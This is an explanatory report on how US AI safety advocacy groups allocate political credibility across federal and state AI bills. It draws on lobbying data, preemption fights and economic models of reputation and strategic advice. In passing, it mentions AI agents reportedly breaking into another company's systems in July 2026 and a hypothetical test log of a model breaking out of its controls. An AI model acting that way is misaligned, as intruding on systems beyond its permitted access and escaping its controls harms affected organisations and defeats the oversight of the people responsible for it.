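# How AI safety advocates allocate limited political credibility across regulatory fights

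## What is political credibility, and why might AI safety groups run short of it?

AI safety advocates are groups that want binding rules on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems (laws usually define these developers by computing power and revenue). In the United States, the groups work largely by persuading legislators and their staff. This depends on political credibility, which is how far lawmakers believe a group's claims and trust its judgement on a bill. Legislators introduce far more AI bills than these small groups can follow, so the groups have to choose which to support, which to oppose and which to leave alone.

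In September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals put one such choice in writing when they told the US Senate the least they would expect of a federal AI law. ARI (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter, which lists safety standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory audits by outsiders, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories also call whistleblower protection and extra chatbot rules for children important, but did not make them conditions.

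### Credibility, capital, access, money and votes

Credibility means that lawmakers and their staff believe a group's claims and trust its judgement, and they may do one without the other. A Senate aide may believe a researcher's warning that a model can break into computer networks, but doubt the same researcher's view that a particular clause will survive in court. Lawmakers can check the claims against events, and can assess the judgement by how they fare after taking the advice.

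Political capital is the wider stock of trust, favours, access and goodwill that a person or group can draw on to get something done. A former committee aide who now lobbies for a trade association has plenty of it, even if nobody believes her numbers. An academic scientist may have little of it because nobody owes him a meeting, even though everyone believes what he says.

These resources run out in different ways. Money runs out when donors stop giving. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted a licensing system for advanced AI, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, according to a former employee, but still closed in 2025 for lack of funds. Staff time is also limited, but a group gets a new supply each week.

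Advocates' access to Congress is limited by how much time staffers have. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, guesses that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Some funders therefore worry that a weak group will use up time that a better one needed. The former employee doubts this, arguing that a member of Congress who sees one good demonstration tends to want another. Both views rest on experience and a few anecdotes.

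An advocate's support in Congress can change with each election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November midterms gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the incoming Senate. That result changed the number of friendly senators for every advocate, regardless of what lawmakers thought of the advocate.

A group's political credibility changes with events rather than on a fixed schedule. It falls when one of the group's claims turns out false, or when a lawmaker regrets following its advice. It can also rise without the group doing anything. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which presumably made people who had warned of such incidents easier to believe. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links a run of new bills to the incident.

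Political credibility is hard to measure. Outward signs include an office accepting a group's edits to a draft or quoting the group when it announces a bill. Three congressional offices quoted the Center for AI Policy in press releases, and offices accepted its edits in three cases, but its former employee says nobody really knows what the work achieved. When Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted a frontier AI bill in July 2026, her office quoted nine organisations praising it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such quotations are weak evidence of trust, since an office picks endorsers who will make its bill look good.

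Safety groups also share a label, so any one of them can damage or improve their collective reputation. Green-Lowe describes some that keep their distance from the label, including organisations focused on catastrophic risk that present themselves as establishment think tanks, and others that stay quiet to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thinks the disguise fails either way. If it works, no politician has a particular reason to call the group in an AI emergency; if it doesn't, staffers have caught the group misrepresenting itself. This doesn't apply to think tanks that really do cover many subjects, but for the others his second point looks right, because being caught damages the reputation the disguise was meant to protect.

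### The groups and their opponents

Eight groups recur in the fights over frontier AI law:

- Encode, which began as a youth organisation, works in Congress and in the states, and co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants to be the first place a Washington office turns with any AI question, including questions about present-day harms.
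- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, argues mostly from national security and has concentrated on the security of AI chips.
- Economic Security Project Action comes from economic policy, where it campaigns on cash support for families and on corporate power.
- The Secure AI Project concentrates on state legislatures, and worked on the frontier safety laws that California and New York enacted in 2025.
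- The Future of Life Institute, which received a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, lobbies on its own account and has also funded Encode.
- ControlAI campaigns in Britain and the United States against the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, has studied the dangers of such systems for two decades and now argues for an international halt to their development.

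The first six signed the September letter as organisations. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual, and ControlAI did not sign. Several other signatories, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, are older groups whose standing in Washington does not come from work on AI.

On the other side, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology firms, opposes state AI bills one at a time and asks Congress for a single national standard. According to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, CCIA objects that companies working across state lines face different definitions, duties and enforcement in each state. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), also wants a single national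 standard. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that its money comes from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and that the network believes regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. According to a tally Gage cites, AI-focused super PACs on all sides spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. The Cato Institute, TechFreedom and the Abundance Institute supply policy arguments for a national standard.

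Gage also distinguishes the safety groups from what she calls AI populists, whose complaint is about who controls AI rather than the technology itself. A legislator who hears from both may not notice the difference.

### How few advocates, and how many bills

In 2025, Green-Lowe tried to count the researchers and advocates working on AI governance in the United States. He went through the websites of the organisations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research jobs, and "government relations associate" and "communications director" as advocacy jobs. He divided managers and support staff according to what their teams did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers, anyone working on recruitment or fundraising for the field, and institutions based abroad. He arrived at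 55.75 full-time equivalent advocates and 202.5 researchers, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

There are reasons to be cautious about Green-Lowe's count. He wrote as his own group was losing its funding, to argue that the field should move people from research into advocacy. He admits to snap judgements about who counted, and he kept the list private, so nobody else can check its entries. He also left out his own ten staff, who would bring the total to about 66. A count of staff would also miss any contract lobbyists. Researchers do some lobbying too, but Green-Lowe still gets a ratio of nearly three to one after assuming that they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals. None of these corrections changes the order of magnitude.

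The nearest newer figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates about 500 full-time equivalents in non-technical AI safety work, up from 100 in 2022. That category is much broader than lobbying American legislators. Both estimates predate the political money of 2026, so the number of advocates is probably higher now.

The bills have multiplied faster. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 in 2024, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. For the same year, CCIA counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 enacted. The trackers evidently define "AI bill" differently. By March 2026, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills in 45 states, more than MultiState counted in all of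 2025.

The 2025 state bills work out to about 22 for each of the advocates Green-Lowe counts, not including any work in Congress. But this ratio overstates the problem. Of the 144 laws enacted in 2025, MultiState classes 67 as dealing with deepfakes, 27 as imposing no mandates and 22 as binding only public bodies. The other 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers of AI, and only two of those were frontier safety laws. A group that cares only about catastrophic risk could therefore ignore most of this legislation, but a group that also works on chatbots or deepfakes could not.

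Legislators' attention is the tighter limit. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) counts 2,247 bills before California's legislators in the current session and 16,078 before New York's. In the fifteen states that enacted the most bills, 2.1% of the laws enacted were mainly about AI, privacy or online platforms. That sample excludes California, which is more active on these subjects. An advocate asking a state senator to care about frontier AI is competing for attention with schools, hospitals and housing.

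Congress has fewer AI bills, but they take different approaches and have different backers. In the week of the September letter, WLRN listed a House bill requiring audits of AI developers, another requiring developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, a planned permanent ban on superintelligence, a planned bill on rogue AI agents, and a Senate bill still under negotiation. A group that endorses all five tells Congress very little about its judgement, while one that endorses a single bill risks annoying the lawmakers behind the other four.

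### How a bill becomes law

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and an outside group that formally backs the bill and helps draft it is called its sponsor. Elsewhere, "sponsor" means the legislator who introduces the bill. Sponsorship ties a group closely to the text, so drafting mistakes become the group's mistakes too.

The bill then goes to a policy committee, which hears supporters and opponents. If it would cost the state money, it then goes to an appropriations committee, which can hold it. After a floor vote, it passes through the same stages in the other house. Members can amend it at each stage, and an author who lacks votes will often accept amendments to get them. When both houses have approved the same text, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but California's legislature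 has not done so in more than forty years, so in practice a veto is final. Opponents who have lost every vote therefore have a last chance with the governor. In Connecticut, where the stages are similar, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, according to Broadband Breakfast, but he signed it.

Congressional committees decide much of a bill's fate. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft AI package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the full package would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. Those that went to the Science Committee cleared it in the summer. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to Energy and Commerce and was still waiting for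 a hearing in mid-September. None of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

The Senate is a second obstacle because most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. Even the incoming Democratic majority of 56 will need at least four Republicans. Certain budget measures, known as reconciliation bills, need only a simple majority. The president can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. In September Donald Trump said that existing powers were enough to deal with technology companies. Reuters took this as a sign that he wouldn't sign new AI rules (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

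Because bills rarely pass on their own, members attach proposals to bills that Congress expects to pass anyway, usually the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In November 2026 members of both parties wanted to use it to tighten controls on AI chip exports, as Lau and colleagues describe. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists chip exports as a subject Congress might act on in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new members. This approach appeals to small groups because a paragraph in such a bill can become law without a separate campaign for 60 votes. But senior members settle the final text among themselves, and a group without access to them may not learn that its paragraph has been cut until the bill is finished.

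### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more of developers than Congress does, or a floor, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lawmakers call the second kind floor preemption. A moratorium goes further than either, since it bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years and need not put any federal rule in their place.

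Congress has considered all of these. In 2025 a group of Republican senators put a ten-year moratorium into a reconciliation bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that turns the clause into a floor. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Reuters reported that the Senate talks in September also covered blocking states from enforcing laws about certain risks from AI models.

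Most of what AI safety groups have won so far is three state frontier safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois, and a single clause in federal legislation could displace them all. Trahan's office told Saxena that the House package would bring those laws under federal control.

Supporters of preempting state AI laws make an economic case. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Supporters' better argument, which doesn't need the estimate, is that a company has to comply with every state's version of the rules. Unions and consumer groups answer that a national standard could limit protections rather than set a minimum,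 just as states are starting to act. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026) raises this worry throughout.

"The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", said Andy Jung of TechFreedom in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). If he is right, delay favours the states, and each state law matters in the federal debate as well as in its own state because it adds to what Congress would have to override.

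The White House has also put pressure on states through a December 2025 executive order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, down from 39 by the same date in 2025, though the number of laws had fallen only from 121 to 109 (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain part of the drop, but he finds no simple pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at risk.

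## Does pressing a proposal use credibility up?

A group that has asked a senator to fight for one AI bill may hesitate to ask her about another, for fear of wearing out her patience. Pressing a proposal uses up favours and staff time, but it doesn't by itself make her doubt what the group tells her. She begins to doubt it when she checks a claim and finds it wrong, or when she suspects that the group would give the same advice whatever the facts were.

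Some people treat credibility like money in an account, which shrinks with every request. Economists usually model it as a belief that rises or falls with evidence. Advocates who work in coalitions tend to describe it as a relationship that gets stronger as people work together more. A group that expects each request to reduce its credibility should save its requests for the most important bill, whereas a group that expects joint work to build credibility should join fights early and often.

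### Capital that runs down

The idea of political capital as a stock comes mostly from studies of presidents. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that a president can command very little and has to persuade people who have their own interests. They decide how far to go along with him partly by his professional reputation, which is their estimate of how skilfully and stubbornly he will use his advantages.

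Paul Light's *The President's Agenda* (1982), based on interviews with White House staff, treats political capital as something like a budget. A president's capital comes largely from his party's seats in Congress, his public approval and his margin of victory. It shrinks over the term, while he and his staff are learning how to do the job. Light therefore advises presidents to send their most important proposals to Congress early.

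Much of that decline would happen even if the president asked for nothing. His party usually loses seats at the midterms, his approval drifts down, and people start thinking about his successor. If he will lose the capital anyway, it makes sense to use it. Neustadt, like the economists, treats a president's standing more as a judgement people form from evidence than as a stock that runs down. He thought a single failure did a president little harm, and worried more about a run of failures that people in Washington would read as a pattern.

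Advocates have favours to call in, though they lack an elected official's term of office and election margin. If a committee chair delays a vote for two weeks because a group asked her to, the group can ask less of her next time, even if everything it told her was true.

Pressing a proposal often uses up the legislator's political capital rather than the advocacy group's. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy argues that policymakers who oppose AI companies use up scarce capital against firms with vast resources and well-known chief executives. A group that ignores the legislator's risk will ask for too much, because a request may take the group only one meeting, while the bill's author may lose her good relations with a large employer in her district.

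Light's point about timing applies to advocates better than the budget analogy does. A friendly committee chair is useful until she loses the position, and no group can save her goodwill for a later Congress.

### A belief that moves with evidence

Here is an invented example. A legislator thinks a group is reliable with probability 0.8. Events bear out 70% of a reliable group's warnings and 30% of an unreliable group's. The group warns her that AI agents will disrupt a hospital's computers within a year, and nothing of the kind happens. An unreliable group was more likely to issue a failed warning than a reliable one, so she revises her belief by Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicted what she saw:

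0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

A second failure lowers her confidence in the group to 0.42, so she now thinks it is probably unreliable. If the first warning had come true, her confidence would have risen from 0.8 to 0.90. One success after one failure returns it to exactly 0.8.

She doesn't expect to trust the group any less after hearing its warning. A failure would lower her trust by 0.17 and a success would raise it by only 0.10, but she gives the warning a 62% chance of coming true. The average of her two possible later levels of trust, weighted by their chances, is therefore 0.8, the same as before.

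After one warning, a reliable group can expect its credibility to average about 0.82, and an unreliable group can expect about 0.71. On this account, a group with good judgement gains nothing by rationing its warnings. A group with bad judgement loses credibility by giving them, but it seldom knows that its judgement is bad.

A lost vote and a false statement give different results under the same arithmetic. All the percentages in this table are invented, and the legislator starts each row at 0.8.

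| What the legislator sees | How likely from a reliable group | How likely from an unreliable group | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning comes true | 70% | 30% | 0.90 |
| A warning fails | 30% | 70% | 0.63 |
| The group's bill loses, and both kinds of group lose equally often | 60% | 60% | 0.80 |
| The group's bill loses, and unreliable groups lose a little more often | 60% | 70% | 0.77 |
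| The group misdescribes what a bill's text does | 5% | 40% | 0.33 |

A bill can fail because a committee runs out of time, the governor vetoes it or an industry has better lobbyists, however careful the group behind it was. A legislator therefore learns little from a defeat about whether the group was right. She learns more if the group had assured her that the bill had the votes, because that forecast was wrong.

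In the table, one false claim about a bill does more damage than two failed warnings about AI itself. Suppose the group says that a bill covers only the largest developers, and a university in the legislator's district finds that it also covers the university's laboratory. Anyone can read a bill, so a careful group almost never makes that mistake.

Two things limit how far this applies to AI policy. First, many of the warnings that matter most to safety groups have no date, so a legislator can't count a warning about human extinction that hasn't come true as either a failure or a success. Her view of the group depends on smaller claims that can be checked sooner, such as whether a model can do what the group said it could. Second, a staffer with very little time for AI may never notice that a warning failed unless somebody points it out.

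### When an adviser knows that the legislator is keeping score

The example above assumes that groups say what they think. But groups also know that lawmakers are judging them, and economists have spent forty years studying how being judged affects the advice people give.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who has to rely on an adviser whose motives she doesn't know. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round, the adviser learns which of two situations holds and gives her a report. She acts on the report, then finds out the truth.

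Solving the game starts with the last round, where an enemy has no reputation left to protect and so no reason to be truthful. In any earlier round a lie would give him away, since the adviser knows the facts and a friend would have reported them. The enemy therefore weighs the gain from lying now against the gain from lying later to somebody who trusts him more. He reports accurately while little is at stake and waits to lie until a decision is big enough to be worth the exposure. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in these models as building trust early and then exploiting it, which destroys the trust from then on.

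A true report therefore raises trust only to the extent that an enemy would have been tempted to lie at that moment. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) illustrates this numerically with a related game. A board has to fill a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, in each of five periods. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. A riskier candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board likes and 0 if he follows the other one. The board sees a one-in-three chance that he shares its preferences. If it were hiring for only one period, it would choose the safe candidate.

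Over five periods, the board hires the risky candidate in each of the first four. If he secretly prefers the other policy, he still follows the board's policy for the first three periods, because keeping the post is worth more to him than getting his way for one period. In the fourth period he follows it with probability one half, and in the fifth he does as he likes. The board's belief that he shares its preference stays at one third through the first three periods, because both kinds of candidate behave the same way. Good conduct in the fourth period raises it to one half.

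A safety group that endorses a popular bill is much like the candidate in his first three periods. Any group would endorse the bill, so a lawmaker learns almost nothing from the endorsement. She learns more when the group tells her something inconvenient to its own cause, for example that a frightening incident she wants to cite in a speech was less serious than the press made it seem.

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study a case closer to that of people who issue warnings. In one example, a health agency wants the public to take precautions all the time, but the public wants to take them only when the risk of infection is high. Suppose the risk is high in 30% of periods and the agency always gives a warning then. It could also exaggerate by giving one in just under 43% of the low-risk periods, and the public would still follow its warnings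 because they would be right more often than not.

Mathevet and colleagues find that, with rare exceptions in their computations, the agency is less likely to invest in its reputation by telling the truth when that reputation is higher. At the highest reputations, it always lies because a little more trust is no longer worth much to it, and people still believe it. By this reasoning, the best-regarded groups and the most eminent scientists are the most tempted to overstate.

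In all of these models, an advocate's good behaviour depends on how much she values being believed later. An advocate who is convinced that the next two years will settle everything expects few later chances to use her credibility. A lawmaker who knows this has a reason to discount what she says, even if she is honest. This applies less to an organisation that has broad aims and expects to operate for many years than to one that expects to win or lose everything on a single law.

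### The honest adviser who shades her advice

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped Sobel's assumption that a friend tells the truth and found that a friend may have a reason to lie. His opening example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to deal with racism. If she tells a policymaker this, he will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action so that he keeps listening to her.

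The same game fits a safety group advising a legislator on whether to regulate. The legislator can't tell whether the group shares her aims or wants as much regulation as possible whatever the facts. The group has some information, which may be wrong. It recommends for or against regulation, she decides, and then everyone sees whether regulation was needed. Later, the same group advises her on a second decision.

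A biased group recommends regulation more often than an honest one does. Recommending regulation therefore makes any group look more biased, and Morris shows that it does so even when the advice turns out to be correct. Write λ for the chance that the group is honest, γ for the chance that its information is right, and ν for the chance that a biased group recommends regulation when its own information points the other way. After a group has recommended regulation and proved right, the legislator's belief that it is honest becomes:

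λγ ÷ (λγ + (1 − λ)(γ + (1 − γ)ν))

This is below λ whenever ν is above zero. Suppose λ = 0.8, γ = 0.75 and the biased group cares equally about both decisions, so in the model it always recommends regulation. If a group recommends regulation, its credibility falls from 0.8 to 0.75 when it proves right and to 0.5 when it proves wrong. If it recommends against regulation, its credibility rises to 1, even when regulation was needed, because a biased group would never have given that advice.

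An honest group therefore gains standing by advising against a rule it believes in. With these numbers the gain is small, and under the formulas the group will still tell the truth unless the second decision matters to it about 34 times as much as the first. A group consulted on a minor labelling bill may well be in that position if it hopes to be heard later on a frontier AI law. When the later decision matters enough, Morris finds that the legislator learns nothing from the first round of advice, because she knows that even an honest group would shade its answer. The loss falls on decisions that are small compared with what comes later.

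AI safety groups do face this suspicion of bias, since opponents often say that these groups would favour regulation regardless of the evidence. But Morris's result holds only if the adviser's information is soft, meaning that nobody can check afterwards what she knew. If she can prove what she saw, concern for her reputation favours honesty. A group that hands a staffer the logs of a test in which a model broke out of its controls is giving hard information, and needn't worry about looking biased. Its claim that an audit requirement is worth the cost would be soft information.

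The direction of the suspected bias matters too. Morris finds that if the legislator thinks the group might be biased either for or against regulation, an honest group can report what it knows, as long as there are only two possible messages. With more than two, advice clusters in the middle. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is also easier to tell apart from a biased one, and many people who work on AI safety would describe themselves as valuing truth in this way.

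A later theoretical paper, *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015), shows that the reverse can also happen. In some circumstances, unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position to protect their reputations. For a safety group, that might mean making a blunt public demand that loses it some allies but convinces people that it isn't softening its views to win favor. Together, the two papers give no general rule that moderate advice protects an honest group's standing, since the effect depends on what the listener already suspects.

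### Trust that grows with use

Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode at 15, takes a much more optimistic view. In a May 2026 interview, she described a coalition against federal preemption that included socially conservative family groups, mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions, singers and actors worried about voice cloning, and AI safety researchers. She doubts they would all have found each other without active coordination and a good deal of trust-building. Encode claims that this trust compounds, since partners who have come to believe in its analysis and integrity give it the benefit of the doubt and will negotiate over particular points in a bill.

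Revanur says the same about a legislator. She says the campaign for California's vetoed SB 1047 established Encode's working relationship with Senator Scott Wiener's office, which Encode then used on his next AI bill. Her account is hard to reconcile with the idea that every request uses up trust, because a long, losing campaign should then have weakened Encode's standing with Wiener's office.

Revanur applied the idea to an opponent as well. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, and a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner. The story spread widely, and Revanur denounced the tactic but kept the response measured. She reasoned that Encode would keep meeting OpenAI's lobbyists in every state, and that criticising the company in good faith would serve Encode better over the years.

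There are reasons to discount the claim somewhat. Revanur runs the organisation whose methods she is describing, and people remember the alliances that lasted. The preemption fight isn't a clean test either, because the companies and the White House were also divided over how much to concede. Much of the trust she describes is between allies. A mothers' group that trusts Encode will turn up to a hearing, which helps with political capital, but that trust doesn't make the senator chairing the hearing believe the testimony.

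The claim is more convincing when a group and an office work together, because they learn the most about each other that way. A staffer who has gone through six drafts with an advocate has seen how she handles dozens of small, checkable points. In terms of the invented example, the staffer has had many chances to update in a few weeks. Compounding is therefore a special case of the belief account, in which the group is reliable and the evidence arrives quickly. An unreliable group that worked this closely with an office would lose trust just as quickly.

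### Lobbying as help

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff give a different reason why working with an office needn't exhaust its staff's patience. They ask why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying were mainly persuasion or an exchange of money for votes.

In their model, a legislator wants progress on several issues but has limited staff, time and information, so working on one issue leaves less for the others. Lobbyists can't change what she wants, but they can make progress on their issue easier for her by writing a draft, finding out which colleagues are wavering or preparing her for a hearing. She then does more on that issue because each hour of work achieves more. Like a matching grant, the help is useful only to a legislator who puts in some effort of her own, so lobbyists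 offer it to their allies.

Suppose an office has 40 staff hours to spare for technology this month, and a whistleblower bill would take all 40. If a group drafts the text and collects the supporting letters, the office can take on the bill in 25 hours and have 15 left for something else. In that case, the group has helped the office even while pressing its proposal hard.

On this account, the scarce resource is effort, both the group's and the legislator's. A group with five staff will run out of time long before a friendly office stops welcoming it. The account fits AI policy well because frontier AI bills are technical and few offices have a specialist. The subsidy is also more useful when legislators have little time for the subject, as they do with AI.

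Hall and Deardorff say much less about offices that are opposed or indifferent. A subsidy to a senator who doesn't want a bill achieves nothing, so a group still has to persuade her, and that takes credibility. Credibility also matters among allies, because an office that uses a group's draft without checking every line is trusting the group not to embarrass it.

### When one group's mistake costs the others

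The accounts so far deal with one group at a time. Jean Tirole, in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), asked what happens when people judge an individual partly by the group he belongs to. In his model, employers hire members of a group but see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they also use what they know about the group as a whole.

If a group has a bad name, employers give its members only tasks in which cheating would do little harm. A member then gains little from behaving well, since employers will distrust him anyway. Members who would behave well if they had more to gain from it therefore cheat, which confirms the group's bad name. A group with a good name stays honest because its members would lose employers' trust by cheating.

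Tirole finds that under some conditions, a group never recovers its reputation after a single burst of bad conduct, even once everyone who misbehaved has left. The people who took part can't easily prove that they have reformed, so employers stay wary of everyone. Newcomers who did nothing wrong face the same wariness, which takes away their own reason to be honest.

For safety groups, the equivalent would be lawmakers trusting the other groups less after one overstates what a model can do or misdescribes a bill. The group that overreaches may gain publicity or donations while the others share the loss of trust, so it has less reason to be careful than if it bore the whole loss itself. This is most likely to happen in a newly elected member's office, where staff may know nothing about Encode or ARI except that both worry about AI.

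The trap is probably weaker in this field than in Tirole's model. There are few groups, they have distinct names, and a committee aide who deals with two of them every week can tell them apart. Each can also build its own record, which is very difficult for members of the group in Tirole's model. A group worried about how other groups behave is better protected by a reputation for accurate work than by avoiding the shared label.

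### What studies of lobbying show

No study has tracked how lawmakers' trust in an advocacy group changes from one request to the next. The closest large body of evidence is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They took a random sample of 98 issues being lobbied on in the US federal government around 1999 to 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years.

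On about 60% of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years. Where it did change, it tended to change substantially. The side with more money won only slightly more often than chance, partly because rich and poor organisations were often on the same side. The best predictor of success was whether a side was defending existing policy, because it could win if nothing happened.

This matters for the table's rows on lost bills. If most attempts to change federal policy fail whoever makes them, a lawmaker who trusted groups less for losing would soon have few left to consult. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the same people met over the same issues for years, which would be surprising if each failed attempt used up some of a group's credibility.

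Their study didn't measure credibility, and most of the organisations in it were established ones. A new group that loses its first three campaigns may also lose funders and volunteers, even if lawmakers still believe it. The sample also predates AI as a legislative issue. Still, existing policy continues to have an advantage, and in the states this now partly helps the safety groups, which have three state laws to defend.

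### What tornado warnings show

The belief account depends on people noticing failed warnings and reacting to them. The best field evidence on whether they do comes from tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false alarms in the United States. If people respond less to the next warning after a false alarm, researchers call this a false-alarm effect.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2004 between places with high and low recent shares of false alarms, adjusting for other influences on casualties. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. If the relationship is causal, false alarms increase casualties in later tornadoes.

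Later surveys conflict on whether false tornado alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although their impressions of how often warnings failed bore no relation to the real figures. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that the actual false-alarm rate in a county didn't predict whether people took shelter. Respondents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

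Simmons and Sutter counted real casualties but couldn't see what people did when the siren went off, so something else about places with many false alarms might explain the deaths. The surveys asked people directly, but what people tell researchers doesn't always match what they do. Together, the studies make it plausible that false alarms do some harm, but unlikely that people revise their trust in warnings as Bayes' rule would require.

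Sheltering in a basement for twenty minutes is little trouble, so it makes sense for a resident to respond to tornado warnings even when three in four are wrong. A legislator takes a much greater political risk by voting for a law that a large employer hates. A group that asks for incident reporting can therefore get by with weaker evidence than one that asks for a halt to development, and a failed warning should do less damage to its request.

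The other difference works against safety groups. Nobody in Alabama is paid to keep track of false tornado warnings, but AI companies and their trade associations employ lobbyists who can bring a list of failed predictions to legislators who would never have remembered them.

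## How do advocacy groups decide which proposals to press?

Two people who have run AI safety groups give different advice on how to choose. Sneha Revanur of Encode favours trying almost everything. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed in 2025, told advocates to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties. Both had limited choice, because tax law, funders, the legislative calendar and the lack of a legislator willing to introduce a bill rule out many campaigns before a group's staff discuss them.

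### Encode's rule: try many things

In May 2026, Revanur told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, "If you do everything, you will win". She recommends trying everything when the situation is so uncertain that a group can't tell which efforts are hopeless until it has made them.

Some invented numbers show when she would be right. Suppose a group can run five small campaigns, each with a 20% chance of success, or put everyone on a single one. If the five succeed or fail independently, the chance of winning at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The single campaign would need a higher chance than that to be the safer choice. But a campaign may need a minimum amount of work to have any real chance. If splitting the staff five ways cuts each campaign's chance to 3%, the chance of winning at least one falls to about 14%. The campaigns also aren't independent if one federal law could override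 every state win.

Encode works in many places. It co-sponsored SB 1047 and its successor SB 53 in California, worked on the New York and Illinois laws, and filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. It has been more selective in Congress. Its federal lobbying report for April to June 2025 listed only three pieces of legislation (Encode AI, 2025): the annual defence bill, the reconciliation bill that contained the moratorium, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

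Encode began with unpaid high school and college students who could flood a congressional office with calls. It moved away from that model because, Revanur says, the effort rarely produced political results. Encode now seems to use many tactics to pursue a few goals.

Revanur also describes limits on what Encode will support, which she calls internal bright lines. When a partner asks Encode to back a child safety bill, for example, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, examines how the bill would affect free speech. Because the limits are internal, outsiders can't tell which bills they have ruled out.

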